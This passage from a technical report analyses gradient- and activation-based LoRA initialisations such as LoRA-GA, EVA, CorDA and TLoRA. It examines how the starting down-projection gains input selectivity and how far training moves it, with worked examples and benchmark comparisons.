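The preprint's practical algorithm subtracts the starting product from the base weight, so the model begins at W0 without the head start that the theory describes. It also rescales the gradients of A and B during training (preconditioning), which helps when learning would otherwise be much slower along some directions than others. On GSM8K with Llama 2-7B, LoRA-One scored 58.1% at rank 128 against 55.1% for LoRA-GA, and 53.8% against 53.6% at rank 8. Given the same sample, both methods start A along the same directions, so the gain at rank 128 is not evidence that LoRA-One finds better directions for A to read.

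*LoRA-DA* objects to the assumption that inputs vary equally in all directions, which is far from true of transformer activations. In the example, G would be the same if the exponent's input were (3, 0, 0) and its error signal only (2/3, 0). The exponent would then have a smaller error than the date, but LoRA-GA would still choose it because its input vector is three times as long.

For a linear layer with squared loss, the distortion is easy to remove. Let H = Σₜ xₜxₜᵀ, which measures how strongly each input direction appears in the sample. The required weight change is then −GH⁻¹. Here H = diag(9, 1, 1), so multiplying G by H⁻¹ shrinks the exponent column from 2 to 2/9 and leaves the date column at 1, which means the weights need to change more for dates than for exponents.

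LoRA-DA makes a correction of this kind using the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. It multiplies the gradient by an approximate inverse of that matrix to get an estimate Δ̂ of the required change. It then computes

Ω = (variance term) − Δ̂ᵀΔ̂

and fills A0 with the r eigenvectors of Ω that have the smallest eigenvalues. Because of the minus sign, these tend to be directions in which the weights need a large change. The variance term is large where the training data determine the weights poorly, which mostly means input directions that the data rarely use. A LoRA-DA row therefore favours inputs for which a large change looks both necessary and well supported. If the variance term and the Fisher correction are both dropped, A0 goes back to the leading right singular vectors of G. With 256 examples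 for the estimates and Llama 2-7B as the base model, LoRA-DA scored 55.0% on GSM8K, LoRA-One 53.7% and LoRA 53.1%.

*LoRA-GA²* (He and Fan, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a gradient computed at W0 reflects only the errors of the untouched model, some of which disappear within a few steps. The method trains the full weights for 64 steps with a memory-saving optimiser, averages the gradients along the way, and then restores the original weights. A0 and B0 both use directions 1 to r from the SVD of the average, and the rows of A0 are scaled by the square roots of the singular values. The method also gives some layers a higher rank than others.

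Suppose the exponent error in the example disappears after four of the 64 steps, while the date error persists. The averages are then 2 × 4/64 = 0.125 for the exponent and 1 for the date, so A0 responds to dates. Averaging gives more weight to errors that last beyond the first steps or appear only after them.

LoRA-GA² uses no residual weight, so its starting matrices are part of the effective update. They change the model slightly before training, in a direction meant to lower the loss, and He and Fan shrink them until the initial loss is lower than without the adapter.

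To test whether following the training path helps, He and Fan compared LoRA-GA² with a version that computed gradients on 64 batches without updating the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three runs, LoRA-GA² scored 73.9% on GSM8K and the fixed-weight version scored 72.1%. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the difference was 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs. Their theoretical argument is weaker than the GSM8K result because it uses the loss ½‖W − W\*‖², where W\* is the best weight matrix. The gradient of this loss at W0 is exactly W0 − W\*, so a single gradient would already have the correct singular vectors.

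TaRA returns to factorising the base weight and uses the gradients only to choose which part to take. *TaRA* looks for a rank-r matrix that could replace W0 while changing the loss gradient as little as possible. Let E = Σₜ gₜgₜᵀ, the counterpart of H for error signals. The method takes the SVD of EW0H, keeps the r largest components, undoes the multiplication by E and H, and splits the result into B0 and A0. It then subtracts their product from W0, as PiSSA does.

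If ũᵢ is the i-th left singular vector of EW0H, row i of A0 is proportional to (Eũᵢ)ᵀW0. The row's activation is therefore the pretrained layer's output along the direction Eũᵢ, up to a constant factor. Once that direction is known, the row's standardised gap can be measured in the base model alone, as with PiSSA.

TaRA also loses track of which errors went with which inputs, because it sums the two separately. Return to the original three tokens, and let W0 = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 5]]. Then H is the identity matrix, E = diag(4, 1), and EW0H = [[4, 0, 0], [0, 0, 5]]. At rank 1, A0 is proportional to (0, 0, 1), so it responds only to the comma, the one token that needed no correction. (TaRA adds a small constant to the diagonals of E and H for numerical stability, which doesn't change the outcome here.)

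This doesn't seem to hurt performance. With Llama 2-7B at rank 32, TaRA averaged 29.3% over five mathematics and coding tests, compared with 28.4% for LoRA-One, 26.5% for PiSSA and 22.9% for LoRA. With the newer Qwen-3-8B, LoRA-One did slightly better than TaRA on commonsense questions, 87.6% to 87.3%. An A0 evidently doesn't need to be aimed at the inputs with the largest errors to get a good score.

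### Is seeding already learning?

A gradient seed is arguably itself a product of learning, since it is computed from labelled examples of the task and the same loss that training minimises. Calling its selectivity "inherited" may therefore seem like a technicality.

The algebra supports the objection. If a row of A starts at zero and is paired with a column of B equal to uᵢ, one step of gradient descent changes the row to −ηcσᵢvᵢ, which is the LoRA-GA seed up to sign and length. This report's definitions would count the resulting selectivity as learned if the optimiser had taken that step, so for a single step the boundary between inherited and learned is partly a convention.

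Zhang, Liu and Chen found that a single full gradient step can substantially improve T5-Base, a small language model. Accuracy on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, rose from 59.0% to 73.0%, about the same as a complete LoRA run at rank 8. Accuracy on QNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence answers a question, rose from 49.3% to 69.1%, but LoRA reached 93.0%.

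A further argument is that training would have found these directions anyway, but the theorem behind it is a poor guide to where an ordinary LoRA run ends up. Zhang, Liu and Chen prove that a randomly initialised A comes to align with the leading singular directions of the first gradient. The proof assumes a linear layer and a very small random start. For a start of the usual size, it would require the gradient's largest singular value to be at least of the order of d^(3κ/4), where d is the input width and κ is the ratio of the gradient's largest to smallest nonzero singular value. With d = 4,096 and κ = 2, that is about 262,000. In their simulations, alignment also got worse as the random start grew larger or the layer wider.

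The objection is right that A0 carries supervised information. A mathematics row in a LoRA-GA seed is evidence that the base model's errors on the sample were associated with mathematical inputs, which a PiSSA seed could never show. But this is evidence about the model before fine-tuning, so it does not show what the adapter learned in training.

The first gradient can easily be dominated by something that takes up little of training. Suppose the training answers all end with a fixed phrase that the base model doesn't expect. The first gradient may mostly reflect that phrase, and A0 will respond to the tokens around it. The model may learn the phrase within a few dozen steps, perhaps mostly through changes in other layers, and spend the remaining thousands of steps learning arithmetic. Each layer's gradient is computed as if the other layers stayed fixed, so many layers can start with a row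 for the same error when a change in one of them would be enough. After training, the unneeded rows may still respond to the phrase, even if the corresponding columns of B have hardly moved and the rows contribute almost nothing to the effective update.

*LoRA-DA* includes an experiment that freezes A at its initial value and trains only B. With the LoRA-DA initialisation, the model scored 49.4% on GSM8K, compared with 41.5% for a random A. The rows of A that LoRA-DA set were clearly useful for the task, and any selectivity they had was there before training.

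## Starting from activations: EVA and CorDA

Like gradient-based initialisations, EVA and CorDA run sample text through the pretrained model, but they don't use a loss or a backward pass. They record the inputs to each layer and compute A0 from them.

### How EVA builds A0

Paischer, Alkin and Deisenroth (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning via Explained Variance Adaptation*, set out the method as follows:

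1. Run a minibatch of the fine-tuning data through the pretrained model and, for each layer, collect the inputs as the rows of a matrix X.
2. Update an incremental SVD of X, which keeps only the leading singular values and vectors, so its memory use doesn't grow with the dataset.
3. Repeat with new minibatches until the right singular vectors settle, meaning that each has a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with its previous version.
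4. Sort the vectors from all layers together by explained variance, and keep as many as the total rank budget allows.
5. Make the kept vectors the rows of A0, set B0 to zero, and train as in ordinary LoRA.

The rows of X are inputs, so its right singular vectors lie in the input space and can be used to initialise A. Because B0 is zero, EVA needs no residual weight and leaves the base weight unmodified. As with LoRA-RLPO, an unmodified base weight therefore doesn't mean that A was initialised randomly.

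For Llama 2-7B on mathematics data, EVA's procedure took about 80 seconds and 90 minibatches of four examples. Shuffling the minibatches left the first ten directions nearly unchanged. Two EVA adapters trained on the same dataset will therefore start with nearly the same leading rows, so a match between them after training could come from the initialisation, as with PiSSA.

Step 4 makes the number of rows part of the seed. Explained variance normally means the share of the total variance that lies along one direction, σⱼ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The score that Paischer and colleagues give is slightly different:

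ξⱼ = σⱼ² / ((M − 1) Σₖ σₖ)

where M is the number of samples. Suppose one layer has singular values 10 and 1, another has 5 and 5, and the budget is three rows. Leaving out the common factor M − 1, the scores are 9.1 and 0.09 for the first layer and 2.5 twice for the second. The first layer gets one row and the second gets two, because its inputs spread over more directions. But the denominator sums the singular values without squaring them, so multiplying every activation in a layer by ten also multiplies its scores by ten. A true share would not change. As printed, the formula favours layers with large activations.

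The setting ρ limits how unevenly EVA can allocate rank across layers, and ρ = 1 gives every layer the same rank. With ρ above 1, EVA usually moved rows from feed-forward matrices to attention matrices. An analyst who counts mathematics rows in such an adapter may find most of them in the attention layers simply because EVA put more rows there.

### The argument from gradient size

Paischer and colleagues say that EVA provably maximises the expected gradient signal at the start of training. Since B0 is zero, only B has a gradient at the first step. For one token with input x and error signal g, that gradient is g(Ax)ᵀ, leaving out the factor α/r, and its squared Frobenius norm is |g|²|Ax|². If g is statistically independent of x, the average over tokens splits into two factors:

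average of |g|² × tr(AHAᵀ)/n

Here H = Σₜ xₜxₜᵀ, as before, and n is the number of tokens. Among all matrices A with r perpendicular rows of length one, the top r eigenvectors of H make the trace as large as possible, and these are the right singular vectors of X. (The restriction on length is necessary, because otherwise doubling A would quadruple the trace.)

The weak step in this proof is the assumption that x and g are independent. Paischer and colleagues justify it by arguing that the pretrained model alone determines g at the start. But the model computes g from the same text that produces x, so there is no reason to expect the two to be unrelated. Independence would also leave an adapter very little to learn. The average of gxᵀ would equal the average of g times the transposed average of x, so the full gradient would have rank 1, with the mean input as its only input direction. Gradient-based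 initialisations use the association between inputs and errors that the proof assumes is absent.

A second gap is that the theorem is about maximising the average size of single-token gradients, whereas the optimiser uses the gradient of a whole batch. Opposite contributions cancel in the batch gradient, so large single-token gradients may be mostly noise.

In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Paischer, Hauzenberger and colleagues add an argument from the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one example changes the model's output on another. The argument requires inputs and error signals to be only weakly correlated, and error signals to be about equally strong in every output direction, which is much the same assumption as before.

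However, a weight change of a given size moves the layer's output most when it reads directions along which the inputs are large, whatever the errors are. In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, EVA did have the largest gradient norm of all the initialisations. This is a reason to expect fast early progress, but the advantage resembles that of PiSSA's long rows, which a higher learning rate can also provide.

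### What EVA gains in practice

Paischer and colleagues tested EVA on 51 tasks in language, images and robotic control. EVA usually had the best average in each area, by small margins. The language results below are percentages, except the GLUE score, which averages accuracies and correlations. The EVA figures for the Llama models use equal ranks.

| Test and base model | LoRA | PiSSA | LoRA-GA | EVA |
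|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight commonsense tasks, Llama 2-7B | 82.2 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2-7B | 59.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 61.9 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| GLUE, RoBERTa-large | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 89.6 |

On 19 image-classification tasks, EVA averaged 79.7% and LoRA 78.4%. One dataset of house numbers accounts for the whole difference. LoRA scored 64.1% on it and EVA 93.2%, and the five LoRA runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 36 points) that some must have failed. Without that dataset, LoRA averages 79.2% and EVA 79.0%.

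The image experiments also test whether EVA's directions matter. A random A with EVA's rank allocation averaged 79.4%, a randomly rotated version of EVA's A0 averaged 79.6%, and A0 with its rows shuffled averaged 79.5%. With B0 at zero, shuffling the rows only renumbers them and shouldn't affect training, so a gap of 0.2 points is probably noise. By that standard, none of these variants differs clearly from EVA. The directions made more difference on language. When Paischer and colleagues initialised LoRA on Llama 2-7B with the directions of least variance, the commonsense average fell from 82.3% to 80.9%.

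### What a high-variance direction reads

Suppose a fraction p of the sampled tokens are mathematical, and let δ be the difference between the average mathematical input and the average of the rest. If both groups have the same internal covariance, then

total covariance = covariance within groups + p(1 − p)δδᵀ

The last term adds variance along δ, the direction that separates the groups. If it is large compared with the variation inside each group, a leading singular vector will point roughly along δ, and the row of A0 set from it will be selective from the start. The term is largest when p is one half and vanishes when p is 1, so the contrast between mathematics and prose adds no variance in a purely mathematical dataset. The leading directions then reflect differences within the dataset, such as those between digits and words or between the prompt template and the worked answer.

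Prompt format can easily dominate an initialisation built from activations. In the commonsense experiments, the prompts were long and the answers were one word each. The training loss ignored the prompt tokens, but Paischer and colleagues kept them in the SVD because the answers alone sometimes had too few tokens for it to converge. The A0 matrices in those runs therefore mainly describe the format of the questions. For the coding tasks, Paischer and colleagues left the prompts out of the SVD.

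EVA also picks up the mean activation unless the activations are centred, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they are. The theorems use an uncentred H, while the algorithm listing subtracts a running mean before each SVD. Without centring, the matrix that EVA decomposes contains an extra term μμᵀ, where μ is the mean input. If μ is long, the first row points almost along it and gives a large value of the same sign on nearly every token. An analyst who looks only at mathematical text would see a row that fires strongly on mathematics. The listing suggests that EVA removes this component, but an unfamiliar implementation needs checking.

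Centring doesn't remove the effect of a few very large coordinates. Suppose most coordinates have variance 1, and one coordinate is zero except on one token in 1,000, where it equals 1,000. Its variance is about 1,000, so the first row of A0 measures that coordinate and almost nothing else. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CorDA*, plotted H for several datasets and saw outlier patterns, which looked alike for tasks of the same kind. If the extreme value occurs on a line break or a delimiter that is common in worked solutions, a reader could mistake the row for a mathematics detector.

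None of this requires the direction to matter for the task. Suppose the sample in the three-token LoRA-GA example contains one exponent, one date and nine commas. The base model makes no error on commas, so the gradient is unchanged and LoRA-GA's row still detects exponents. But H becomes diag(1, 1, 9), and at rank 1 an uncentred EVA row is (0, 0, 1), which detects commas. With centring, the row is (1, 1, −2)/√6. Its activation is −0.82 on commas and 0.41 on both exponents and dates, so it separates commas from the other tokens but doesn't distinguish exponents from dates, the two tokens that need correcting.

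A row needs some variance to be selective, since a row that gives the same value on every token can't separate anything. But variance also includes the spread within each group, which increases the denominator of the standardised gap. High variance can therefore make a row more or less selective, and finding out which requires measuring the row on both groups, as in the example in a later section.

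Paischer and colleagues also tried linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate labelled classes, but its incremental updates were unstable. If it had worked, A0 would have been selective for the task's classes by design.

### CorDA: the base weight, weighted by data

CorDA combines the base weight with the input statistics. Yang and colleagues place the sampled inputs in the columns of X and compute C = XXᵀ. They call C a covariance matrix, but it is the uncentred sum H under another name. (It is not the within-group covariance in the standardised gap, for which the letter C stood earlier.) They then decompose the product

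W0C = UΣVᵀ

and multiply by the inverse of C to recover the base weight:

W0 = UΣVᵀC⁻¹

This writes W0 as a sum of components, sorted by how strongly the layer responds to the sampled text. CorDA moves r of them into the adapter. On the chosen components,

A0 = Σ^(1/2)VᵀC⁻¹ and B0 = UΣ^(1/2)

and the frozen matrix is W0 − B0A0, which is correct when α = r. C may have no inverse, or an unreliable one. CorDA then adds a small positive number to its diagonal and doubles the number until CC⁻¹ is close enough to the identity matrix.

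The method has two modes, which use different data and opposite ends of the spectrum.

| Mode | Text used to compute C | Components in the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-preserved | General-knowledge questions, from TriviaQA or Natural Questions | The r smallest |
| Instruction-previewed | Instructions and responses from the fine-tuning data | The r largest |

The first mode freezes the components the layer uses most when processing factual questions, so that fine-tuning disturbs them less. The second mode trains the components the layer uses most when processing the new task's text.

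The earlier example, W0 = diag(4, 1), shows how the data change the initialisation. Suppose the first coordinate is large on mathematics and the second on dates. PiSSA's rank-1 row is (2, 0). If the fine-tuning text gives C = diag(1, 9), then W0C = diag(4, 9), and the second component becomes the larger one. CorDA's instruction-previewed row is 3 × (0, 1/9) = (0, 1/3), so the adapter starts by reading dates. In the knowledge-preserved mode, the same C would give (2, 0).

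Multiplying W0C = UΣVᵀ by uᵢᵀ from the left and by C⁻¹ from the right shows that row i of A0 equals uᵢᵀW0/√σᵢ. A CorDA row therefore measures the base layer's output along uᵢ, just as a PiSSA row does, and the data only determine which output directions come first. Without the C⁻¹, the rows would be singular vectors of W0C and would lose this property.

In the knowledge-preserved mode, as in PiSSA, A0 does not depend on the fine-tuning data. But the method chooses the rows because they respond weakly to factual questions. Such a row may therefore separate mathematical text from trivia well, even though no mathematical text was used to build it.

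Yang and colleagues checked how well the decomposition captures the sampled text by deleting the smallest components from every layer of Llama 2-7B. When the decomposition used 256 samples from the same source as the evaluation text, the model predicted that text almost as well after losing 1,024 components per layer as it had before. With an ordinary SVD, its predictions became very poor. So the large components hold what the base model uses on such text. But this is evidence about an existing ability, and the parts of a layer that already work well on mathematics may not be the parts that fine-tuning has to change.

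For fine-tuning on mathematics at rank 128, they report these scores:

| Method | GSM8K | NQ open (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before fine-tuning | – | 15.0 |
| LoRA | 42.7 | 1.9 |
| PiSSA | 51.5 | 1.0 |
| CorDA, knowledge-preserved | 44.6 | 9.4 |
| CorDA, instruction-previewed | 53.9 | – |

The first mode protects factual recall. Training the smallest components of an ordinary SVD left the NQ open score at only 4.2%. Computing C from Wikipedia text raised it to 7.2%, and using TriviaQA questions instead raised it to 8.9%, so the choice of text matters and the benefit carries over between question datasets. All these variants scored between 43.0% and 44.8% on GSM8K.

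Other groups have reported mixed results for CorDA on new tasks. In *TLoRA*, CorDA scored 54.4% on GSM8K against LoRA's 44.8% at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but 79.2% on commonsense tasks against LoRA's 83.6% at 10⁻⁴. The tasks and ranks also differed, so the learning rate may not be the cause, but PiSSA showed a similar pattern. Paischer and colleagues found that CorDA's training collapsed for some random seeds, even after they tuned its sample size in consultation with the CorDA team.

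### ConsNoTrainLoRA and TLoRA

Das, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ConsNoTrainLoRA*, use the inputs to guess the fine-tuned weight itself. They make two rough assumptions about how the pretraining and fine-tuning inputs are related, solve for the target weight, and split the SVD of its difference from W0 between A0 and B0. In the simplest of three versions, they assume that the layer gives the same outputs on both sets of inputs and that the product of the two input matrices is the identity. The target is then W0C⁺, where C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of C, which inverts C only along directions the data span. In the other two versions, they either match the covariances of the outputs or assume a constant shift between the two sets.

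In the simplest version, the difference from W0 along an input direction where C has a nonzero eigenvalue λ is W0 multiplied by 1/λ − 1. This can be very large when λ is small, so A0 may favour directions that barely appear in the fine-tuning data, the reverse of EVA's choice. Because C is a sum over tokens, λ grows with the batch size, so the batch size can also change which directions come first.

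The method still did well at teaching an image generator a new subject from a few photographs. In the supplementary material, Das and colleagues report that it scored 64.6 for likeness at rank 128, compared with 62.7 for LoRA and 62.2 for EVA. EVA scored higher than LoRA at ranks 64 and 32.

TLoRA starts from the same product W0C as CorDA but skips the inverse. It sets A to the top r right singular vectors of W0C and B to zero, then freezes A and trains only B, so all selectivity in its down-projection comes from the initialisation. For example, let W0 = (1, 0), a layer with one output that ignores its second input, and let the sample consist of the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0). Then C = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and W0C = (2, 1). TLoRA's row is proportional to (2, 1), so it also reads the second coordinate, only because that coordinate is correlated with the first. CorDA applies the inverse, so its row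 is proportional to (2, 1)C⁻¹ = (1, 0), which is what the layer reads.

*TLoRA* derives its choice of A from the optimum for the case where A is frozen, the training target is a known weight change Δ and the loss is squared error. The best A is then VᵣᵀC^(−1/2), where Vᵣ holds the top r right singular vectors of ΔC^(1/2). Since Δ is unknown before training, the method uses W0 instead. To support this substitution, the paper reports an average overlap of 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the leading directions of W0C^(1/2) and those of ΔC^(1/2) after full fine-tuning. But both products contain C^(1/2), so if a few directions dominate C, the two would overlap considerably even if W0 and Δ had nothing in common. The comparison lacks a control with a random matrix in place of W0.

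The second approximation drops C^(−1/2), because multiplying by it amplified noise so much that training failed. The paper defends using W0C by showing that the singular vectors of W0C overlap by 0.908 with those of W0C^(1/2). This compares the vectors before the multiplication by C^(−1/2), so it doesn't show that TLoRA's A is close to the optimum.

The performance evidence is better, though it comes from single runs. With A frozen and equal ranks, Llama 2-7B scored 33.2% on GSM8K when A was initialised randomly, 43.4% when it was initialised from the singular vectors of W0, and 51.8% from those of W0C. Using input statistics as well as the base weight evidently helps, at least at the low learning rate used. In the complete method, training A as well raised the score only from 56.3% to 57.0%, so an adapter can perform well even if its read directions are never trained.

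### Inputs without errors

Initialisations built from activations are related to those built from gradients. In LoRA-GA, EVA and TLoRA, each row of A0 is, up to scaling, a weighted sum of the sampled inputs xₜ, and the methods differ in the weights.

| Method | Weight of input xₜ in row i |
|---|---|
| LoRA-GA | uᵢ·gₜ, the error signal along uᵢ |
| TLoRA | uᵢ·W0xₜ, the base layer's output along uᵢ |
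| EVA, uncentred | vᵢ·xₜ, the input's own component along the row |

CorDA uses TLoRA's weights and then multiplies the sum by C⁻¹. Only LoRA-GA's weights contain the loss. TLoRA uses the loss separately, to give more rows and larger scaling factors to matrices with large gradients. This affects how many directions each matrix gets, but not their order.

Correct answers can still influence an activation seed as text the model reads. CorDA's instruction-previewed mode runs the responses through the model along with the instructions, so C reflects what good answers look like but not whether the model would have produced them anyway.

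The difference is clearest in classification, where the label never enters the model as text. For example, the same sentences might be labelled for whether they are grammatical in one task and whether they are about sport in another. EVA gives both tasks the same A0 because the layers receive the same inputs, while LoRA-GA gives them different ones because the errors differ. If an EVA adapter trained on the grammar task has a row that responds to sport, the row may have done so since initialisation, because sport was one of the main ways the sentences varied.

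## How far training moves the down-projection

An EVA row that responds to inputs about sport before training may respond to something else afterwards. The further a row moves from its starting value, the less of its initialisation it keeps. That distance depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the size of the starting entries as well as the task.

### The first steps

Recall the gradients of the two matrices, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's full weight:

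∇A = (α/r)BᵀG  and  ∇B = (α/r)GAᵀ

B appears in the first formula because a small change dA in A changes the layer's weight by (α/r)B dA, and A appears in the second for the same reason. Including a residual weight changes neither formula, because that weight stays constant during training.

Ordinary LoRA and EVA start B at zero, so the gradient of the loss with respect to A is zero at the first step. A can change from the first step in PiSSA, MiLoRA and LoRA-GA, which start B at nonzero values.

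With plain gradient descent, A changes slowly at first if B0 is zero. The first step sets B to −ηcGA0ᵀ, where η is the learning rate and c is α/r. If G has barely changed by the second step, that step changes A by about η²c²A0GᵀG. The change in A is therefore of order η², compared with order η for B. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues rely on this difference when they compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

The same formula gives the direction of the early movement. If σᵢ and vᵢ are the singular values and right singular vectors of G, the step multiplies each row's component along vᵢ by 1 + η²c²σᵢ². This enlarges any component a row already has along vᵢ, while a row perpendicular to vᵢ stays perpendicular. Training therefore begins by amplifying the selectivity that A already had by chance.

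Adam removes most of the delay. It divides a running average of each entry's gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a tiny gradient can produce nearly as large a step as a big one. With the usual settings, if an entry's gradient is zero at the first step and nonzero at the second, the entry moves by about 0.74η at the second step. Starting B at zero therefore delays A by roughly one step, and the order-η² result does not imply that A will stay near A0 in an ordinary Adam run.

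### How far Adam can carry a row

A common default draws the entries of A uniformly between −1/√d_in and 1/√d_in. With d_in = 4,096, their root-mean-square size is about 0.009. Adam moves an entry by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 1,000 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁴ can move it by up to about 0.2, or 22 times its typical starting size, if every step has the same sign. If the signs are random, the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, and the entry ends about 0.006 from where it began.

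Even the random walk moves a row by 0.7 of its own length, almost entirely at right angles to the starting direction, which turns the row by about 35 degrees. Real gradients fall somewhere between the two extremes. A learning rate that decays during the run shortens both distances, but the arithmetic still doesn't guarantee that A stays close to its starting values.

Larger starting entries and lower learning rates both reduce the relative movement, and some seeded methods use both. Lee and colleagues compared ten methods, including ordinary LoRA, and tuned each one's learning rate over a grid with four values per factor of ten. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, the ten methods' best mathematics scores differed by at most 0.84 points. For a smaller group of methods on three larger models, the gaps between best scores at the same rank ranged from 0.43 to 1.81 points.

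The learning rates that produced those scores differed much more. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best rate was about three times lower than LoRA's for MiLoRA, ten times lower for PiSSA, and about 18 times lower for OLoRA and LoRA-GA. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the loss at the start of training, which was about ten times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA. A given change in A changes the layer's weight by B times that change, so a large B0 makes the loss more sensitive to A and calls for smaller steps. The gap between PiSSA and LoRA was smaller on Gemma-3-1B with a batch size of 64, where PiSSA did best at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and LoRA at 6.3 × 10⁻⁴.

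The table below applies the Qwen ratios to a run of 1,000 steps with 4,096 inputs. The last two columns give the distance a row moves, divided by its starting length.

| Start | Row length | Typical entry | Learning rate | Random signs | Same sign throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default LoRA | 0.58 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 | 22 |
| MiLoRA, singular value 1 | 1 | 0.016 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 | 4 |
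| PiSSA, singular value 16 | 4 | 0.063 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The PiSSA row can turn by at most about 19 degrees, even if every step pushes every entry the same way. The singular values here are illustrative, but 1 is reasonable for MiLoRA. In three layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that the 16 smallest singular values of the feed-forward matrices averaged between 0.46 and 1.73, depending on the matrix. MiLoRA's rows in such a model are at least as long as the default ones. Running PiSSA at LoRA's usual learning rate would move its rows ten times further than the table shows.

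### A larger first update need not turn the rows further

The bound mentioned earlier, that PiSSA's first weight change is at least σᵣ times that of the same start without singular values, might seem to contradict the table. (Here σᵣ is the r-th singular value of the base weight, and the unscaled start is the version of OLoRA without a QR decomposition.)

To prove the bound, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write G as a sum of pieces uᵢvⱼᵀ, using the singular vectors of W0. With the unscaled start, the first step multiplies each piece by the number of its indices, i and j, that are at most r. PiSSA's first step instead multiplies the piece by the sum of the singular values for those indices, each of which is at least σᵣ. Ignoring terms of order η², every piece of PiSSA's update, and therefore the whole update, is at least σᵣ times as large as with the unscaled start.

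This is a statement about the layer's weight, and the rows of A behave differently. After one step of plain gradient descent, row i of a PiSSA adapter is

√σᵢ(vᵢᵀ − ηc uᵢᵀG)

and the corresponding row of the unscaled start is vᵢᵀ − ηc uᵢᵀG. The two rows point in exactly the same direction. PiSSA's larger B0 gives A a larger gradient, but A's own rows are longer by the same factor, so they turn by the same angle. With Adam, the larger gradient no longer produces a larger step, and the longer row turns less. A PiSSA adapter can therefore change the model quickly while its read directions hardly move.

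### Measurements on random starts

Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B separately on classification and summarisation examples from Dolly-15K, an open set of instructions and answers. They attached rank-8 adapters to the query matrices and varied whether the runs shared a random start. To compare two down-projections, they used the principal angles between the spaces spanned by their rows:

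similarity = (1/r)‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²

where the columns of U₁ and U₂ are perpendicular, unit-length directions spanning the two spaces, and the double bars are the Frobenius norm. The result is the average squared cosine of the angles, from 0 for perpendicular spaces to 1 for identical ones. Two unrelated random A matrices would score about r/d_in, or 0.002 here.

The A matrices for the two tasks were highly similar when they started from the same initialisation. Those with different initialisations had little in common, even when trained on the same task. Ban and Ji compared one adapter before and after training and found that A had barely changed, while B had changed a great deal. They saw the same contrast in Qwen2-7B.

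Zhu and colleagues had found the same dependence on initialisation in RoBERTa-large. They trained on one task with five random seeds, on four tasks with the same initialisation, and on four tasks with different initialisations. The A matrices were similar only when runs shared an initialisation. Their similarity measure, based on canonical correlations, also compares spaces rather than individual rows. The B matrices were similar across seeds on the same task but not across tasks.

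These results are good evidence that training does not pull every A towards the same task-specific space, but weaker evidence that A learns little. For example, suppose two rank-1 adapters start from unrelated random rows, and training adds the same learned component to both, 0.28 times as long as the initial row. The similarity of the trained rows is only about 0.005, which would look like zero on a plot.

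Short training runs may also explain much of the small change in A. In a follow-up with two separate datasets of 1,493 examples, three epochs take about 70 or 140 updates, depending on whether the reported batch size of 32 already includes gradient accumulation. At Ban and Ji's learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, 70 steps with random signs would move a default row by 0.28 of its length and leave a similarity of about 0.93. A run of several thousand steps could move A much further.

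Part of the contrast between A and B comes from their different starting values. B starts at zero, so Ban and Ji took their "before" checkpoint from the second step, when B held only the result of the first update or two. Adding 0.003 to each entry changes that early B almost completely, but it changes an A with entries near 0.009 by only about a third.

Ban and Ji also split the changes in A and B into magnitude and direction, and report that A changed mainly in magnitude. However, they did this column by column, and a read direction is a row of A. At rank 1, each column of A is a single number, so its direction changes only if its sign flips. If the row goes from (1, 1) to (1, 3), the column measure shows only a change in magnitude, although the row has turned by about 27 degrees.

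### Does A change or not?

Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*, appear to disagree with Ban and Ji. In federated learning, several parties, called clients, train on their own data and share only model updates with a central server. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large for three clients on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The trained A matrices had higher cosine similarity across clients than the B matrices. Guo and colleagues also compared each client's trained A with its starting A and concluded that training does update A.

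Both findings can be true because the matrix can change and still be very similar to its initial value. RoBERTa-large has 1,024 inputs per attention matrix, so default entries of A are about 0.018 in size. If training moves every entry by 0.001, a plot of the differences will show changes everywhere, but the cosine similarity between the old and new matrices will be about 0.998. The metrics also respond differently to the same movement. If a row moves at right angles to itself by 0.7 of its length, its cosine similarity with its initial value is 0.82, but the squared cosine is 0.67. Principal angles stay the same when training mixes the rows without leaving the space they span, although the entrywise cosine changes.

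A shared start is a simpler explanation for why the clients' A matrices are alike than the one Guo and colleagues give. Independent random matrices of this size have a cosine similarity near zero, so if the clients started from different matrices, training would have to produce the same rows in the same order to make them alike. Guo and colleagues say that A learns general knowledge and B learns what is specific to each client. They support this with a linear model in which the best A for a fixed B doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs. But the best A in that model does depend on the weight change that the task requires, so it isn't general in the relevant sense.

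Ban and Ji tested the reading that A holds general knowledge by giving each of eight clients a different language task and evaluating every client's model on all eight tasks. The average score for word overlap with the reference answers was 66.3 when the clients shared B and 44.3 when they shared A. If A held the general knowledge, sharing A should have produced the higher score.

An adapter's design can also slow the training of A. In some multi-task designs, several B matrices share a single A, and the gradient of A is the sum of a contribution from each B. Ban and Ji found that these contributions often conflicted and that the gradient of the shared A was close to zero.

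### A small turn can carry a lot of selectivity

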